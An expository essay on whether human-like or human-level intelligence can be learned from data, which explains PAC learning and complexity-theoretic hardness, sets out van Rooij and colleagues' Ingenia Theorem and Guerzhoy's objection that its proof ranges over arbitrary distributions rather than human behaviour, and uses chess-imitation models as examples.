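# Defining human-level and human-like intelligence precisely enough to say whether it can be learned

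## What human-level, human-like, learnable and intractable mean

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with broad ability at about the human level. Researchers disagree about whether a system could reach that level by learning from data, and some hold that existing systems already have. Part of the disagreement is about facts, but much of it arises because "human-level" and "human-like" have no agreed exact meaning. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claimed a formal proof that building "human(-like or -level) cognition" is intractable, which means roughly that no method could do it with feasible resources. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, replied that the proof falls short, arguing among other things that such a proof needs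 a precise definition of "human-like" behaviour.

### Three ways to match a person at chess

A chess program can be human-level without being human-like. Stockfish finds moves far beyond human capability, according to *Otter* (2026), a paper on imitating human players, so it is human-level if that means playing at least as well as people do. But it does not play like a person. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) measured how often Stockfish and Leela, an engine built on a neural network, choose the move that a human player chose in the same position. The closest version of Leela matched 46% of human moves, and every version of Stockfish matched fewer. One version of Leela matched 40% whether the humans were rated 1100, 1500 or 1900 (a higher rating means a stronger player). Players that far apart in skill choose different moves, so an engine that matches them all equally well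 is not imitating any of them.

Other programs, such as Maia, are designed to imitate people. Maia is trained on human games to predict what players at a given level would play. *Playing Dumb* (2026) describes its successor, Maia-2, as a single model with 11 rating categories, from below 1100 to 2000 and above, whose objective is to match human play in the chosen category, including mistakes. In its lowest category, Maia-2 should lose to most club players by making the kinds of mistakes beginners make.

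A system could also match people in how it arrives at its answers. *Theory Before the Test* (van Rooij and Baggio, 2021) gives the example of two machines that multiply, one by the schoolbook method of partial products and the other by repeated addition. Their answers are identical, but they can be told apart by how long they take. Repeated addition takes twice as long for 24 × *N* as for 12 × *N*, while the time for partial products goes up in steps with the number of digits.

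A machine may match people in performance, behaviour or process. "Human-level" describes equal performance, however the machine achieves it, and "human-like" describes the same behaviour, including errors, or a similar process. Van Rooij and colleagues treat "human-like or -level" as one target. Stockfish is a reason to keep the two apart, because it beats people at chess without playing like them. A proof that machines cannot copy human behaviour would therefore leave open whether they can equal or beat human performance.

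### What a formal target leaves out

To prove a theorem about an informal notion, someone must first replace the notion with a formal target, which is a mathematical object such as a function, a probability distribution or a score. For human behaviour in general, van Rooij and colleagues use a probability distribution over pairs of a situation and a response. For human-like chess, the usual target is move-matching accuracy, which *Chessformer* (2026) defines as the rate at which a model correctly predicts the move a human made in a real game. According to *Amadeus* (2026), the Maia-3 models built on Chessformer reach 57.1%.

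The number is exact, but it leaves out a fair amount of what makes play human. *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess* (2026) notes that the training data for the Maia line omit every position after a player first drops below 30 seconds on the clock, so the models aren't trained on hurried play. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) sets a broader goal than matching moves. Its program, Allie, also imitates how long people think and when they resign.

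*Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors* (2026) also objects that move accuracy fails to capture the natural variability of human decisions. Suppose 60% of players castle in some position and 40% push a pawn. A program that always castles scores 60%, and so does one that predicts the exact split, because the measure counts only its top choice. No program could score 100% in that position. This makes 57.1% hard to interpret, because the shortfall includes both the program's errors and differences between people.

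Formalising also forces choices that the verbal idea leaves open. van Rooij and Baggio use the example of an animal that visits feeding sites in an order that gives "a good trade-off" between food and travel. That could mean the most food for a limited amount of travel, the least travel for a required amount of food, or the largest difference between the two, and each of these defines a different function.

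van Rooij (2015), in *How the curse of intractability can be cognitive science's blessing*, has names for two ways in which a formal target can miss the ability it stands for. An *undergeneralisation* gives the right outputs but covers only some of the situations that people can handle. An *overgeneralisation* covers all of those situations and others that people cannot handle. Chess data without time scrambles give an undergeneralisation. For claims of impossibility the overgeneralisation is the greater danger, because a target can be hard on account of the very cases that do not belong to the human ability.

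### Learning from examples

The standard mathematical meaning of "learnable" goes back to *A Theory of the Learnable*, by the computer scientist Leslie Valiant (1984). In his model, the learner must learn a concept, which is a rule that determines whether an object fits, and each object is a list of *t* yes-or-no properties. The learner receives random positive examples from a distribution it does not know. In some versions, it may also ask whether an object it chooses fits the concept. It must then produce a program that recognises the concept.

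A learner that sees only a random sample can't be expected to be perfect, so Valiant relaxed the requirement in two ways, both controlled by an adjustable number *h*. The learner must produce a good program with probability at least 1 − 1/*h*. A good program never accepts a negative example, and the positive examples it misses have a total probability of at most 1/*h*. With *h* = 100, the learner must produce a good program at least 99 times in 100, and that program may miss at most 1% of the positive examples. Valiant remarked that separate numbers for error and confidence would be more precise, and he also described a variant that allows false positives. The running time must be polynomial in *h*, in *t* and in the size of the program to be learned. This also limits the number of examples, since reading each one takes time.

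This definition requires accuracy only on the distribution that supplied the examples, so a learner of human behaviour may do well on everyday situations and badly on rare ones. It also requires the learner to succeed for every concept in some class. Any single concept is trivially learnable by a program with the answer built in, so "human behaviour is learnable" means little until someone specifies the class of possible behaviours among which the learner has to find the human one.

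### Feasible and infeasible cost

A method runs in polynomial time if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the input size *n*, such as *n*² or *n*³. Exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, outpaces any fixed power as *n* increases. Van Rooij calculates that at 1,000 steps a second, a method that needs 2ⁿ steps takes 12 days for *n* = 30 and 35,000 years for *n* = 50. A method that needs *n*² steps would take two and a half seconds for *n* = 50. With a computer a thousand times as fast, the exponential method could handle inputs only about ten units larger in the same time. A problem is intractable if it can be solved in principle, but no method solves it in polynomial time.

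The usual evidence that a problem is intractable is a proof that it is NP-hard. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a yes can be checked quickly, given a suitable proof of it. Van de Pol, van Rooij and Szymanik (2018), in *Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic*, give the example of the travelling salesperson problem, which asks whether a round trip can visit each city in a set once and stay within a given length. A proposed route is quick to check, but finding one may take very long. A problem is NP-hard if a polynomial method for it would yield polynomial methods for everything in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP), but nobody has proved this, so NP-hardness is evidence of intractability only if the conjecture is true.

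Proofs of hardness usually work by reduction. They start with a problem A that is already known to be hard and show how a solver for problem B could be used to solve A quickly. A fast method for B would then give a fast method for A, and since A has no fast method, neither does B. The 2024 theorem about learning human-like behaviour is proved this way.

If a special case of a problem is hard, any more general problem that contains it is also hard, but a hard general problem can have easy special cases. The feeding problem above, as van Rooij and Baggio formulate it, is as hard as the travelling salesperson problem, but the difficulty disappears if the animal never deals with more than five sites. An overgeneralised formal target may therefore be intractable even when the human ability it contains is tractable.

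NP-hardness also describes the worst case. Every fast method fails on some inputs, but other inputs can be easy. Van de Pol and colleagues observe that the traveling salesperson problem is almost trivial when the cities lie on a circle, and stays fairly easy when only a few lie inside it. Average-case hardness is a stronger property, which means that every fast method fails on typical inputs from a stated distribution. Cryptography needs average-case hardness because a cipher that resisted attack only for a few rare keys would protect hardly anyone.

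*Task-independent metrics of computational hardness predict human cognitive performance* reports that measures based on the structure of individual instances captured differences in people's performance across several NP-complete problems (the hardest problems in NP). People evidently attempt problems that are intractable in general, and how well they do depends on the instance. A worst-case result about a human ability does not show how often people encounter the hard instances.

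### Why learning needs assumptions

Computing time limits learning, but even with unlimited time, the number of possible functions would still limit it. With *n* bits of input there are 2ⁿ possible inputs, and a yes-or-no function can give either answer for each, so there are 2^(2ⁿ) such functions. For *n* = 3, there are 8 inputs and 256 functions, and for *n* = 10, there are 1,024 inputs and about 1.8 × 10³⁰⁸ functions.

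Suppose a learner has seen the correct answers for five of the eight inputs in the small case. Eight functions still fit those answers, one for each way to fill in the three missing ones. On any missing input, four of those functions give yes and four give no. More data does not change this. After 1,000 of the 1,024 inputs in the larger case, nearly 17 million functions remain, and they split evenly on every unseen input. So, averaged over all functions with equal weight, every learner is right exactly half the time on new inputs, whatever its method. This is a simple form of the *no-free-lunch* theorems, mostly associated with the mathematician David Wolpert.

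To choose among functions that fit the data equally well, a learner must assume that some are more likely than others or rule some out. These assumptions are its inductive bias. Valiant illustrates the need for them with an urn of marbles. If every marble may be of a different type, a small sample reveals almost nothing about the rest. If the urn holds only ten types, his formula guarantees that there is a better than 99% chance that the types found in about 2,900 draws account for at least 99% of the marbles.

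One class that Valiant proved learnable shows how a bias works. Each rule in the class is a list of conditions that must all hold, and each condition is a short "or" statement, such as "it has wings or it does not fly". The learner starts with every possible condition of the permitted length and removes each one that a positive example fails to satisfy. With 100 properties and at most two parts per condition, there are fewer than 8 million possible conditions, and Valiant's bound comes to about 1.6 billion examples for *h* = 100. That is far fewer than the roughly 1.3 × 10³⁰ possible objects, and nearly all of the reduction comes from restricting the rules to short conditions.

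The no-free-lunch result applies to people as much as to machines, and it is not evidence that human behaviour can't be learned. It averages performance over all functions, almost all of which have no pattern, while human behaviour has many patterns. A learner's success on human behaviour depends on whether its bias suits those patterns.

### Quick to run, hard to find

Cognitive scientists widely support one assumption about those patterns, the *tractable cognition thesis*. It holds that people have only those cognitive capacities that a mind with limited resources can exercise in a realistic time. Besold and Robere (2013), in *A Note on Tractability and Artificial Intelligence*, trace it to the recognition that human brains are finite systems. van de Pol and colleagues distinguish two precise versions. The stricter one admits only capacities that take polynomial time. The looser one also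 admits problems whose computing time grows explosively only with some feature that stays small in practice, such as the number of cities inside the circle. Both versions give a necessary condition but not a sufficient one, because many functions that are quick to compute have nothing to do with the mind.

The fact that brains exercise a capacity quickly does not show that a machine can learn it. If cognition is a form of computation, then some fast program for the capacity exists, but it may not be feasible to find that program from examples. Valiant gave the reason in 1984. A good cipher is quick to run for anyone who has the key, but an observer without the key, even one who can choose messages and see them encrypted, cannot feasibly find a program that approximates the cipher. So if good ciphers exist, some functions are easy to compute but infeasible to learn.

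van Rooij and colleagues rely on the same gap, for they allow that every candidate program runs in polynomial time and maintain that finding the right one is intractable all the same. Adolfi, van de Braak and Woensdregt (2024), in *From Empirical Problem-Solving to Theoretical Problem-Finding Perspectives on the Cognitive Sciences*, likewise list learnability as a constraint separate from tractability.

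The gap may exist in nature too. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) examines three proposals for how cognition could be tractable, including the idea that the mind is a toolbox of simple rules adapted to its surroundings. All three appeal to evolution, and the paper argues that this only moves the intractability there, since evolution would have to find the right tools. But evolution and childhood together did produce human minds, so such minds can be acquired by at least one route, even if a very long one. The cipher is also an imperfect comparison, because its designers choose it to defeat learners and nobody designed human behaviour that way.

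## The case that learning human-like behaviour is provably intractable

If human thought is a form of computation, then at least one program that behaves like a person must exist, since brains already run it. Van Rooij and colleagues accept this, but deny that anyone could find such a program by learning from examples in a realistic amount of time. Some researchers and companies claim that AGI is close, and inevitable if machine learning keeps advancing at its present pace. Van Rooij and colleagues think these claims confuse what is possible in principle with what people can do in practice.

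To make the case as strong as possible, they imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who works under far better conditions than any real developer, and try to prove that even Dr. Ingenia would fail. The proof is about human-like behaviour, which they define as doing something that people might do in the same situation, but they also apply the conclusion to human-level systems.

### Dr. Ingenia's advantages

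Dr. Ingenia can repeatedly draw examples of human behaviour, each pairing a situation with a response. The examples are an unbiased sample, with no errors or irrelevant details. Real developers lack such data. They train mostly on internet text that has lost its context, and they don't know exactly who produced each piece, what situation prompted it or where one behaviour ends and the next begins.

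Dr. Ingenia can also use any learning method, including those that nobody has invented yet. A suitable program exists, and there may be many.

The standard for success is also very low. Dr. Ingenia needs only a modest chance of producing a program that works, and the program needs to act like a person only slightly more often than one that guesses at random.

These concessions strengthen the argument, because van Rooij and colleagues want a lower bound on the difficulty of the real task. If the task is infeasible with perfect data, it is also infeasible with worse data. If no feasible method can do even slightly better than chance, none can match people closely.

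### AI-by-Learning in symbols

AI-by-Learning, the formal version of the task, represents everything as strings of ones and zeros. A situation *s* is a string of *n* bits, so the set *S* of all situations has 2ⁿ members, just over a million for *n* = 20. A behaviour *b* is a string of *m* bits, and the set *B* of all behaviours has eight members for *m* = 3.

In any situation *s*, the behaviours that people might show form a set *B*ₛ, which is always smaller than *B*, the set of all behaviours. Suppose a stranger asks for the time, and two of the eight behaviours are human responses: telling the time and apologising for not having a watch. A program that picks a behaviour at random then responds acceptably with probability |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| = 2/8, or 25%.

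This is more lenient than move-matching accuracy in chess. In a position where 60% of players castle and 40% push a pawn, both moves belong to *B*ₛ, so a program that always castles gets a perfect score.

The examples come from a distribution *D*, which determines how often situations arise and how people respond to them. *D*ₙ is the distribution for situations of length *n*. Dr. Ingenia has to find an algorithm *A* that takes a situation *s* and returns a behaviour, *A*(*s*). The algorithm needs a description, *L*_A, in a programming language that Dr. Ingenia considers suitable. To exclude languages far too weak to capture human thought, the language must be able to express at least feedforward neural networks, logical circuits or finite-state machines (simple devices with a fixed number of internal states). The authors think a language that can express any computation would be more realistic,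 because people can in principle carry out any computation with pen and paper, but their proof doesn't need one.

In keeping with the tractable cognition thesis, they also permit languages in which every program runs in polynomial time.

The description can be at most *K* bits long, where *K* is the memory available to store the program. Dr. Ingenia can buy more memory, but then faces the same problem with a larger *K*.

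AI-by-Learning is the following task. Given *K* and a way to sample from *D*, find a description *L*_A, no longer than *K*, of an algorithm *A* that with probability at least δ(*n*) satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*), for *s* drawn from *D*ₙ.

The left-hand side is the probability that the program behaves in a human-like way in a randomly drawn situation. The margin ε(*n*) is the amount by which that probability has to exceed chance. With ε = 0.05, the program in the example has to respond acceptably at least 30% of the time. An unlucky sample of examples can make the learning process fail, so δ(*n*) is the probability that it produces such a program. With δ = 0.1, up to nine attempts in ten may fail.

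Both quantities may shrink as the length of a situation, *n* bits, grows, but only at a polynomial rate, which means that for some fixed power *d* they must stay at or above 1/*n*ᵈ once *n* is large enough. The authors call such functions *non-negligible*. If *d* = 2, a program for 100-bit situations has to beat chance by only 0.01 percentage points, so 25.01% would be enough when chance is 25%. Valiant's definition of learning demands much more, because it lets the user ask for a program as close to perfect as they like.

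### Perfect-vs-Chance

The proof is a reduction, so it starts from a problem whose hardness someone else has already proved. That problem is Perfect-vs-Chance. It concerns strings of *n* bits, each with a label of 0 or 1, and a size limit *k*. The solver can draw labelled strings from a distribution, and knows in advance that one of two cases holds:

1. Some efficient program no longer than *k* predicts every label correctly.
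2. No program of that length, however slowly it runs, predicts the labels with a probability above 1/2 + 2^(−n^(1−δ)).

The δ in the second case is a constant between 0 and 1, unrelated to δ(*n*) above. The term that contains it is tiny for long strings. With δ = 0.5 and *n* = 10,000, the term is about 8 × 10⁻³¹, whereas 1/*n*² is 10⁻⁸. Short programs in the second case are therefore practically no better than a coin flip. The solver has to decide which case holds.

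Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that distinguishing these two cases is NP-hard, even though they are so different. The proof answered a question about learning efficient programs that had been open for three decades.

In Hirahara's theorem, the perfect program in the first case computes a parity, meaning it outputs 1 if an odd number of certain positions in the string contain a 1. Gaussian elimination, a standard method from algebra, quickly finds a parity rule that fits the data. Determining whether a short program can express the rule is hard. "Every third position" is a short description however long the string is, but an arbitrary selection from 1,000 positions takes about 1,000 bits to write down. Hirahara uses pseudorandom generators (procedures that stretch a short random string into a longer one that looks random) as a form of encryption.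 A program too small to contain the hidden information can't predict the labels, much as an observer without the key can't imitate Valiant's cipher.

The hardness result depends on the size limit. If *k* were well above *n*, the solver could find a parity rule by algebra, write it down within the limit and check it on new strings. Hirahara's proof therefore covers cases where the permitted program is about as short as a single input, or shorter. Nobody has proved NP-hardness for learners that may output any efficient program without a tight limit on its size, and Hirahara describes a fundamental obstacle to such a proof. The theorem about AI-by-Learning has the same limitation. It rules out a fast method that succeeds for every *K*, including very small ones, but an engineer with plenty of memory may not need such a method.

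Hirahara's version gives the solver a complete circuit that generates the labelled strings, while the version in van Rooij and colleagues' proof gives it only samples. This difference does not undermine the proof, because anyone who has the circuit can run it to produce samples, so a fast method that needs only samples would also solve Hirahara's version.

### How a fast learner would solve a hard problem

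Van Rooij and colleagues show that anyone with a fast method for AI-by-Learning could use it to solve Perfect-vs-Chance. They treat the strings as situations and the two labels as behaviours, and they set *K* equal to *k*. Chance level is then one half. They run the learning method on samples from the distribution to get a program, then test the program on fresh samples, because it could score well on the old ones just by memorising them.

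If a perfect program exists, AI-by-Learning has a solution, and the learning method must, with probability at least δ(*n*), find a program that beats chance. If no short program can do noticeably better than chance, the method can't return one that does. So the procedure outputs "yes, a perfect program exists" if the returned program clearly beats chance on the fresh samples, and "no" otherwise.

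For example, if ε = 0.05, a successful run returns a program that is right at least 55% of the time, whereas in the second case no program is right more than about 50% of the time. The natural threshold is halfway between, at 52.5%. The test then gives a wrong answer only if the measured score is off by at least 0.025. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, the probability of an error that large is at most 2e^(−2N × 0.025²) for *N* samples. This bound falls below 1% at about 4,240 samples.

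The learning method may fail, so one run isn't enough. If it succeeds only one time in ten, the probability that 44 runs all fail is just under 1%. But each run is also another chance for a useless program to pass the test by luck. Keeping the total risk of that under 1% takes about 7,270 samples per test, or about 320,000 in total. The procedure bases its answer on the program with the highest score.

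The number of test samples grows as 1/ε², where ε is the margin. With ε = 0.01, a single test at the 1% level takes about 106,000 samples. If the margin shrinks as 1/*n*², the number of samples grows roughly as *n*⁴, which is still polynomial. If the margin were exponentially small, the number would grow exponentially and the procedure would no longer be fast. This is why the definition of AI-by-Learning requires non-negligible margins.

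Everything in the procedure apart from the learning method is fast, so if the learning method were fast too, the procedure would solve Perfect-vs-Chance in polynomial time. That would contradict the problem's hardness. The authors conclude that AI-by-Learning is intractable and call this the *Ingenia Theorem*. The argument doesn't depend on how the learning method works, so it applies to neural networks and to methods that nobody has thought of yet.

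The proof that AI-by-Learning is intractable assumes that NP is not contained in BPP, the class of problems with fast randomised methods that are almost always right. This assumption is unproved. The proof needs it because Hirahara's reduction and the procedure above both use random choices, and the procedure also has a small probability of error, so a fast learner would imply only that every problem in NP has a method of this randomised kind. The assumption is at least as strong as P ≠ NP, because any ordinary polynomial-time method also counts as a randomised one. Most computer scientists believe it, so relying on it isn't a serious weakness, but the proof is conditional, like other proofs from NP-hardness.

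The authors call Perfect-vs-Chance "somewhat unnatural" and say that it has no special connection to human cognition. The reduction doesn't need such a connection, because a method for AI-by-Learning must work on any distribution it is given. Guerzhoy, however, argues that there are barriers to proofs of this kind.

### Why the authors reject inevitability

Van Rooij and colleagues direct the Ingenia Theorem mainly at the claim that AGI is inevitable. They describe building human-like AI as a search through possible programs. Anyone who says the search is bound to succeed in practice must have a procedure that finds the right program in a realistic time, and must be able to prove that it does. According to the theorem, no such procedure can exist. They conclude that anyone who says we are on a fast track to inevitable human-like AI is contradicting themselves.

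This argument works only against the strong claim that AGI is inevitable. A forecaster who thinks AGI is likely, but admits that development may fail, hasn't claimed to have a procedure guaranteed to produce it. The paper also claims that any system built in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to be anything like a human mind, or even like one coherent capacity of a mind. The theorem doesn't supply such a probability. It rules out a fast method that always meets the standard, but doesn't establish how often a fast method would meet it by chance or on an easy case.

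They also argue that developers can't avoid the problem by building separate models of language, reasoning and perception and then combining them. Their first reason is that these capacities are already domain-general. People can talk or reason about an unlimited range of situations, so a model of language alone would face the same difficulty as a model of the whole mind. Their second reason is that if developers could feasibly model smaller pieces and feasibly combine them, they would have a feasible way to model all of cognition, which the theorem excludes. This shows only that the two steps can't both be feasible, so developers might still succeed in modelling every piece but have no feasible way to combine them.

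### Decoys and impressive systems

Every existing AI system came from a training process that ended, either because the method was fast or because the developers stopped a slow one early. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that in both cases the resulting system can't be a solution to AI-by-Learning and can't capture human behaviour even approximately. They call such systems *decoys* because people mistake them for something like a human mind.

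They also say that however much AI improves, it will be "wrong in exponentially many situations". This could be true even of a very good system. There are about 10³⁰ possible 100-bit situations, so a program that gets 99% of them right is still wrong in about 10²⁸. The number of errors grows exponentially with the number of bits, even if the error rate stays at 1%.

A stronger claim is that existing systems fail the theorem's standard, which is only to beat chance by a small margin. This is false for narrow tasks. Maia-3 predicts 57.1% of human chess moves, far more than random guessing among the legal moves would. But the authors don't regard chess as a fair test, because the board is fixed, the pieces are few and the rules are well defined. Their example of human intelligence is a person who can play a game of chess, work out why the opponent has left the room in anger, and later use the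 episode in a novel. So they would need to show that systems do no better than chance across that range of situations, and the theorem alone can't establish this for any particular system.

The paper acknowledges that its conclusion seems to contradict everyday experience with AI, and gives two reasons why systems can look more human than they are. First, researchers often treat an improvement over the previous best score as if it were good accuracy, when a score only describes performance on some dataset by some measure. Second, many tests are too easy. The paper cites studies from 2023 in which apparent likeness to humans did not hold up under closer testing, including one on speech recognition and one on less frequent aspects of language. It predicts that this cycle of claims and debunking will continue for as long as the field ignores the intractability of the problem.

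The studies support the warning about easy tests, but they cover only the models tested, and later models might do better. The theory is also difficult to refute, because its defenders can count any failure on a demanding test as confirmation and dismiss any pass by saying the test wasn't demanding enough. To make the theory testable, they would have to specify beforehand which test a decoy could not pass.

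The authors' main concern is the effect on cognitive science. They reject *makeism*, their name for the view that it is possible to build cognition in a computer and that doing so is enough to explain it. Some makeists add that nobody can explain cognition without building it. The authors trace the view back to early AI researchers such as Herbert Simon, who in 1957 already spoke of machines that think, learn and create. If building cognition is infeasible, makeism can't succeed as a research programme, and its products will mislead the psychologists who study them. The authors still recommend using computation to state theories precisely and to prove what those theories imply. They count their own paper as an example, since it reaches a conclusion about cognition without building a model of any human capacity.

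### The claim in 2026

Van Rooij and Guest, two of the six authors, returned to the argument in a 2026 article for psychologists, *Combining Psychology with Artificial Intelligence*. They treat the Ingenia Theorem as established and draw practical lessons from it. Radboud University's news release about the article, *Psychologists shouldn't replace thinking with AI*, quotes van Rooij's summary: "At best, you'll be able to produce a decoy". She adds that even with astronomical resources, technology companies won't get close to human-level cognition.

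The article also says that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. The theorem describes how the required computation grows as situations become more complex, but it gives no figure for the complexity of human life, so it does not imply any particular length of time. Suppose that a computer performs 10¹⁸ steps a second and that the sun has five billion years left. A method that needs 2ⁿ steps would take longer than that once *n* reaches about 117. A method that needs 2^(n/100) steps is also exponential, but it would not take that long until *n* reaches about 11,700. Nobody can calculate how long Dr. Ingenia would need without knowing the actual growth rate and the value of *n* for human situations.

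Most of the article concerns research practice. Van Rooij and Guest warn psychologists against using AI systems in place of human participants, because they think this would mean studying decoys instead of people. They also argue that a system can predict behaviour without explaining it. Tide tables, for example, don't explain the tides, and people used them to make predictions long before anyone knew that the moon's gravity was involved. This second argument doesn't depend on the theorem, and would apply even to a machine that predicted human behaviour perfectly.

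They also argue that finding a scientific theory that explains a human capacity is itself intractable, so a fast automated procedure for producing theories could only produce more decoys. They base this on the 2024 theorem and a separate 2021 paper about the difficulty of cognitive science. Their alternative is slow work in which scientists propose theories, expect many to be wrong, and analyse mathematically what each can and can't explain.

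According to a footnote in the article's preprint, the Ingenia Theorem implies that AI systems can't predict human-level performance on cognitive tasks "in a domain-general sense", but they may predict or imitate people on "well-circumscribed tasks". Success at chess, or on any single psychological experiment, is therefore compatible with this position. The article doesn't specify how many such tasks a system would have to master, or how varied they would have to be, before its ability counted as domain-general.

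## The objection that the proof does not describe human behaviour

Michael Guerzhoy of the University of Toronto accepts van Rooij and colleagues' proof but denies that it is about people. He thinks they show that no fast method can learn every possible pattern of behaviour, which leaves open whether a fast method could learn the human pattern. His objection, like the theorem, mainly concerns human-like behaviour.

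He posted the critique in 2024. *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism* (Guerzhoy, 2026) lists it as a 2026 publication in *Computational Brain & Behavior*, which also published the original paper. Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a formal reply, so the original paper is the main source for their side of the dispute.

### Two meanings of *D*

The objection concerns *D*, the distribution that supplies Dr. Ingenia's examples. Van Rooij and colleagues introduce *D* as a description of how people may behave in different situations. They assume that it is generated by the cognition of one person or of a finite group of people.

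The formal statement of AI-by-Learning omits this assumption. It gives the learner a way to sample from a distribution, but doesn't require the distribution to have anything to do with people. The proof relies on this because it takes an arbitrary instance of Perfect-vs-Chance and runs the learning method on whatever distribution comes with it. According to Guerzhoy, the paper's appendix specifies that the method will learn "regardless of the distribution". The only restriction is that the distribution be *polytime-sampleable*, meaning that an efficient program can draw samples from it.

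Suppose first that *D* means human behaviour. A method then solves AI-by-Learning if it can learn from human data. Imagine that a sceptic tries to use such a method to solve Perfect-vs-Chance by running it on strings whose labels follow a hidden parity rule. The method works on conversations and chess games, but it finds no pattern in these strings and returns a program that is right half the time. The sceptic wrongly concludes that no perfect program exists. So the method doesn't solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and its existence doesn't contradict the hardness of that problem. Guerzhoy thinks that if a method for learning human behaviour exists, it is likely to be of this kind.

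If *D* can be any polytime-sampleable distribution, the method must also succeed on the parity strings, and the proof works. But AI-by-Learning is then the general problem of learning functions from examples, so its name is misleading. Guerzhoy points out that computer scientists have known since Valiant's 1984 paper that some functions can't feasibly be learned.

This slightly understates the theorem's contribution. Valiant's argument assumes that good ciphers exist, while the Ingenia Theorem needs only the weaker assumption that NP is not contained in BPP. But that improvement comes from Hirahara's work, depends on his tight limit on program size, and doesn't make the result any more relevant to human behaviour.

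The proof shows that for every fast method, there is some distribution on which it fails. A proof about human-like AI would have to show that every fast method fails on one particular distribution, the human one.

Guerzhoy adds that this distribution is far from arbitrary. For example, natural images have a hierarchical structure, and human chess moves obey the rules of chess. If a program names a move by its starting and finishing squares, it has 64 × 63 = 4,032 possible answers, but a typical middlegame position has only 30 or 40 legal moves. The rules therefore exclude about 99% of the answers, even without any information about how people play. A learner that must work for every distribution can't rely on such structure.

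### Replacing human behaviour with image recognition

Guerzhoy also applies the proof to ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs that researchers use to train and test image-recognition systems. He notes that one could replace "AGI" in the proof with "image recognition in ImageNet" without altering its mathematical structure, with photographs in place of situations and labels in place of behaviours. The argument then implies that learning to classify the photographs is intractable. Yet neural networks have successfully learned to do this since 2012, so something must be wrong with the argument.

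Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that ImageNet is too narrow to count. They already set chess aside for that reason, and the list of ImageNet categories is as fixed as the rules of chess. They could also say that intractability is about how the computation required grows with the size of the input, while the photographs in any collection have a limited size.

Sorting images by brightness avoids the second answer, because images can have any number of pixels. Suppose an image gets the label 1 if its average pixel brightness is above some cut-off, and 0 otherwise. A learner can arrange the labelled examples from darkest to lightest and see where the labels change, which takes little time even for very large images. But if *D* first means images with brightness labels, and then any polytime-sampleable distribution, the same argument "proves" that learning to sort images by brightness is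 intractable.

Sorting by brightness is narrow, so the first answer remains. But no step of the reduction uses the breadth of human intelligence, so breadth can't explain why the argument would work for people and fail for brightness. Excluding very weak programming languages doesn't help either, because the permitted languages can also express a brightness rule.

### Hard problems with easy cases

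Satisfiability, a standard problem in computer science, is also hard in general but easy in some special cases. The problem is to decide whether a list of conditions can all hold at once, where each condition is an "or" statement about variables that are true or false. The general problem is NP-hard, and it remains so when each condition has at most three parts. The version with at most two parts per condition, called 2-SAT, is easy.

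Suppose a party host has three conditions: Ann or Bob comes, Ann stays away or Bob comes, and Bob stays away or Carol comes. Bob must come, because the first condition requires him if Ann stays away and the second requires him if she comes. The third condition then requires Carol. When each condition has two parts, ruling out one forces the other, so a program can work through the consequences quickly even in a very long list. When each has three parts, ruling out one still leaves a choice, and the number of combinations to check can multiply.

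A proof that satisfiability is hard does not show that 2-SAT, the special case with two-part conditions, is hard. Showing that would require translating hard problems into 2-SAT. Similarly, a proof about human-like AI would have to translate hard problems into data about human behaviour, but van Rooij and colleagues translate Perfect-vs-Chance only into data of an unrestricted kind. Human behaviour could still be hard to learn, because some special cases are as hard as the general problem, including satisfiability with three-part conditions. Nobody has shown whether human behaviour is more like that case or like 2-SAT.

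This undermines the claim that the theorem gives a lower bound on the difficulty of building human-like AI. Dr. Ingenia's task is easier than a real developer's in some ways, but it is harder in another because the method must work for every distribution, while a real developer's only has to work for human behaviour. The difficulty of Dr. Ingenia's task therefore can't serve as a lower bound on the difficulty of the real one.

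### What Guerzhoy concedes

Guerzhoy grants that the proof can work if AI-by-Learning is defined as in the formal statement and the appendix. He also thinks it is conceptually possible to look for a reduction that does involve human behaviour, although none exists if learning that behaviour isn't NP-hard. In the 2026 taxonomy, he credits van Rooij and colleagues with making their argument precise enough to analyse, which let him identify the flaw. He says they proved that, under standard assumptions, there are polytime-sampleable functions that systems like language models can't learn.

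Guerzhoy doesn't claim to have shown the opposite either. He agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that there is no proof that AGI is inevitable. A learner of human behaviour would need a suitable inductive bias, and he accepts that people may never find one. But as far as he knows, nobody has proved that finding one is mathematically impossible.

The taxonomy does give a reason to doubt that human-level language is out of reach. Physical processes on Earth produced organisms that have it. Guerzhoy argues that if producing such organisms is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place. He finds it easier to doubt P ≠ NP. But his own critique suggests a third possibility, that the general problem is intractable and evolution's case of it was easy. Evolution also didn't work by copying recorded human behaviour, so its success is weak evidence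 that a machine could learn from such records.

### A stock reply that beats chance

A further problem arises if *D* means human behaviour, because a program can beat chance by a non-negligible margin without being anything like a person. The following calculation illustrates this, and is not from van Rooij and colleagues or Guerzhoy.

Suppose that a behaviour is a string of 20 bits, so there are 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 possible behaviours, and that 1,000 of them are acceptable in any given situation. A behaviour picked at random is then acceptable with probability 1,000/1,048,576, or about 0.1%. If the reply "Sorry, I don't know." is acceptable in 10% of situations, a program that ignores the situation and always gives that reply scores 10%, about 100 times chance. It therefore beats chance by any required margin up to 9.9 percentage points. It also fits within almost any memory limit, because it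 stores only one 20-bit string and an instruction to output it.

Dr. Ingenia could find this program by picking the most common response in the data. Suppose people choose evenly among the 1,000 acceptable behaviours wherever the stock reply is acceptable. The reply then makes up 0.01% of the examples, or about 10 in a sample of 100,000. The average behaviour appears about 0.1 times in a sample that size, so the stock reply will usually be the most common unless another reply is also unusually frequent.

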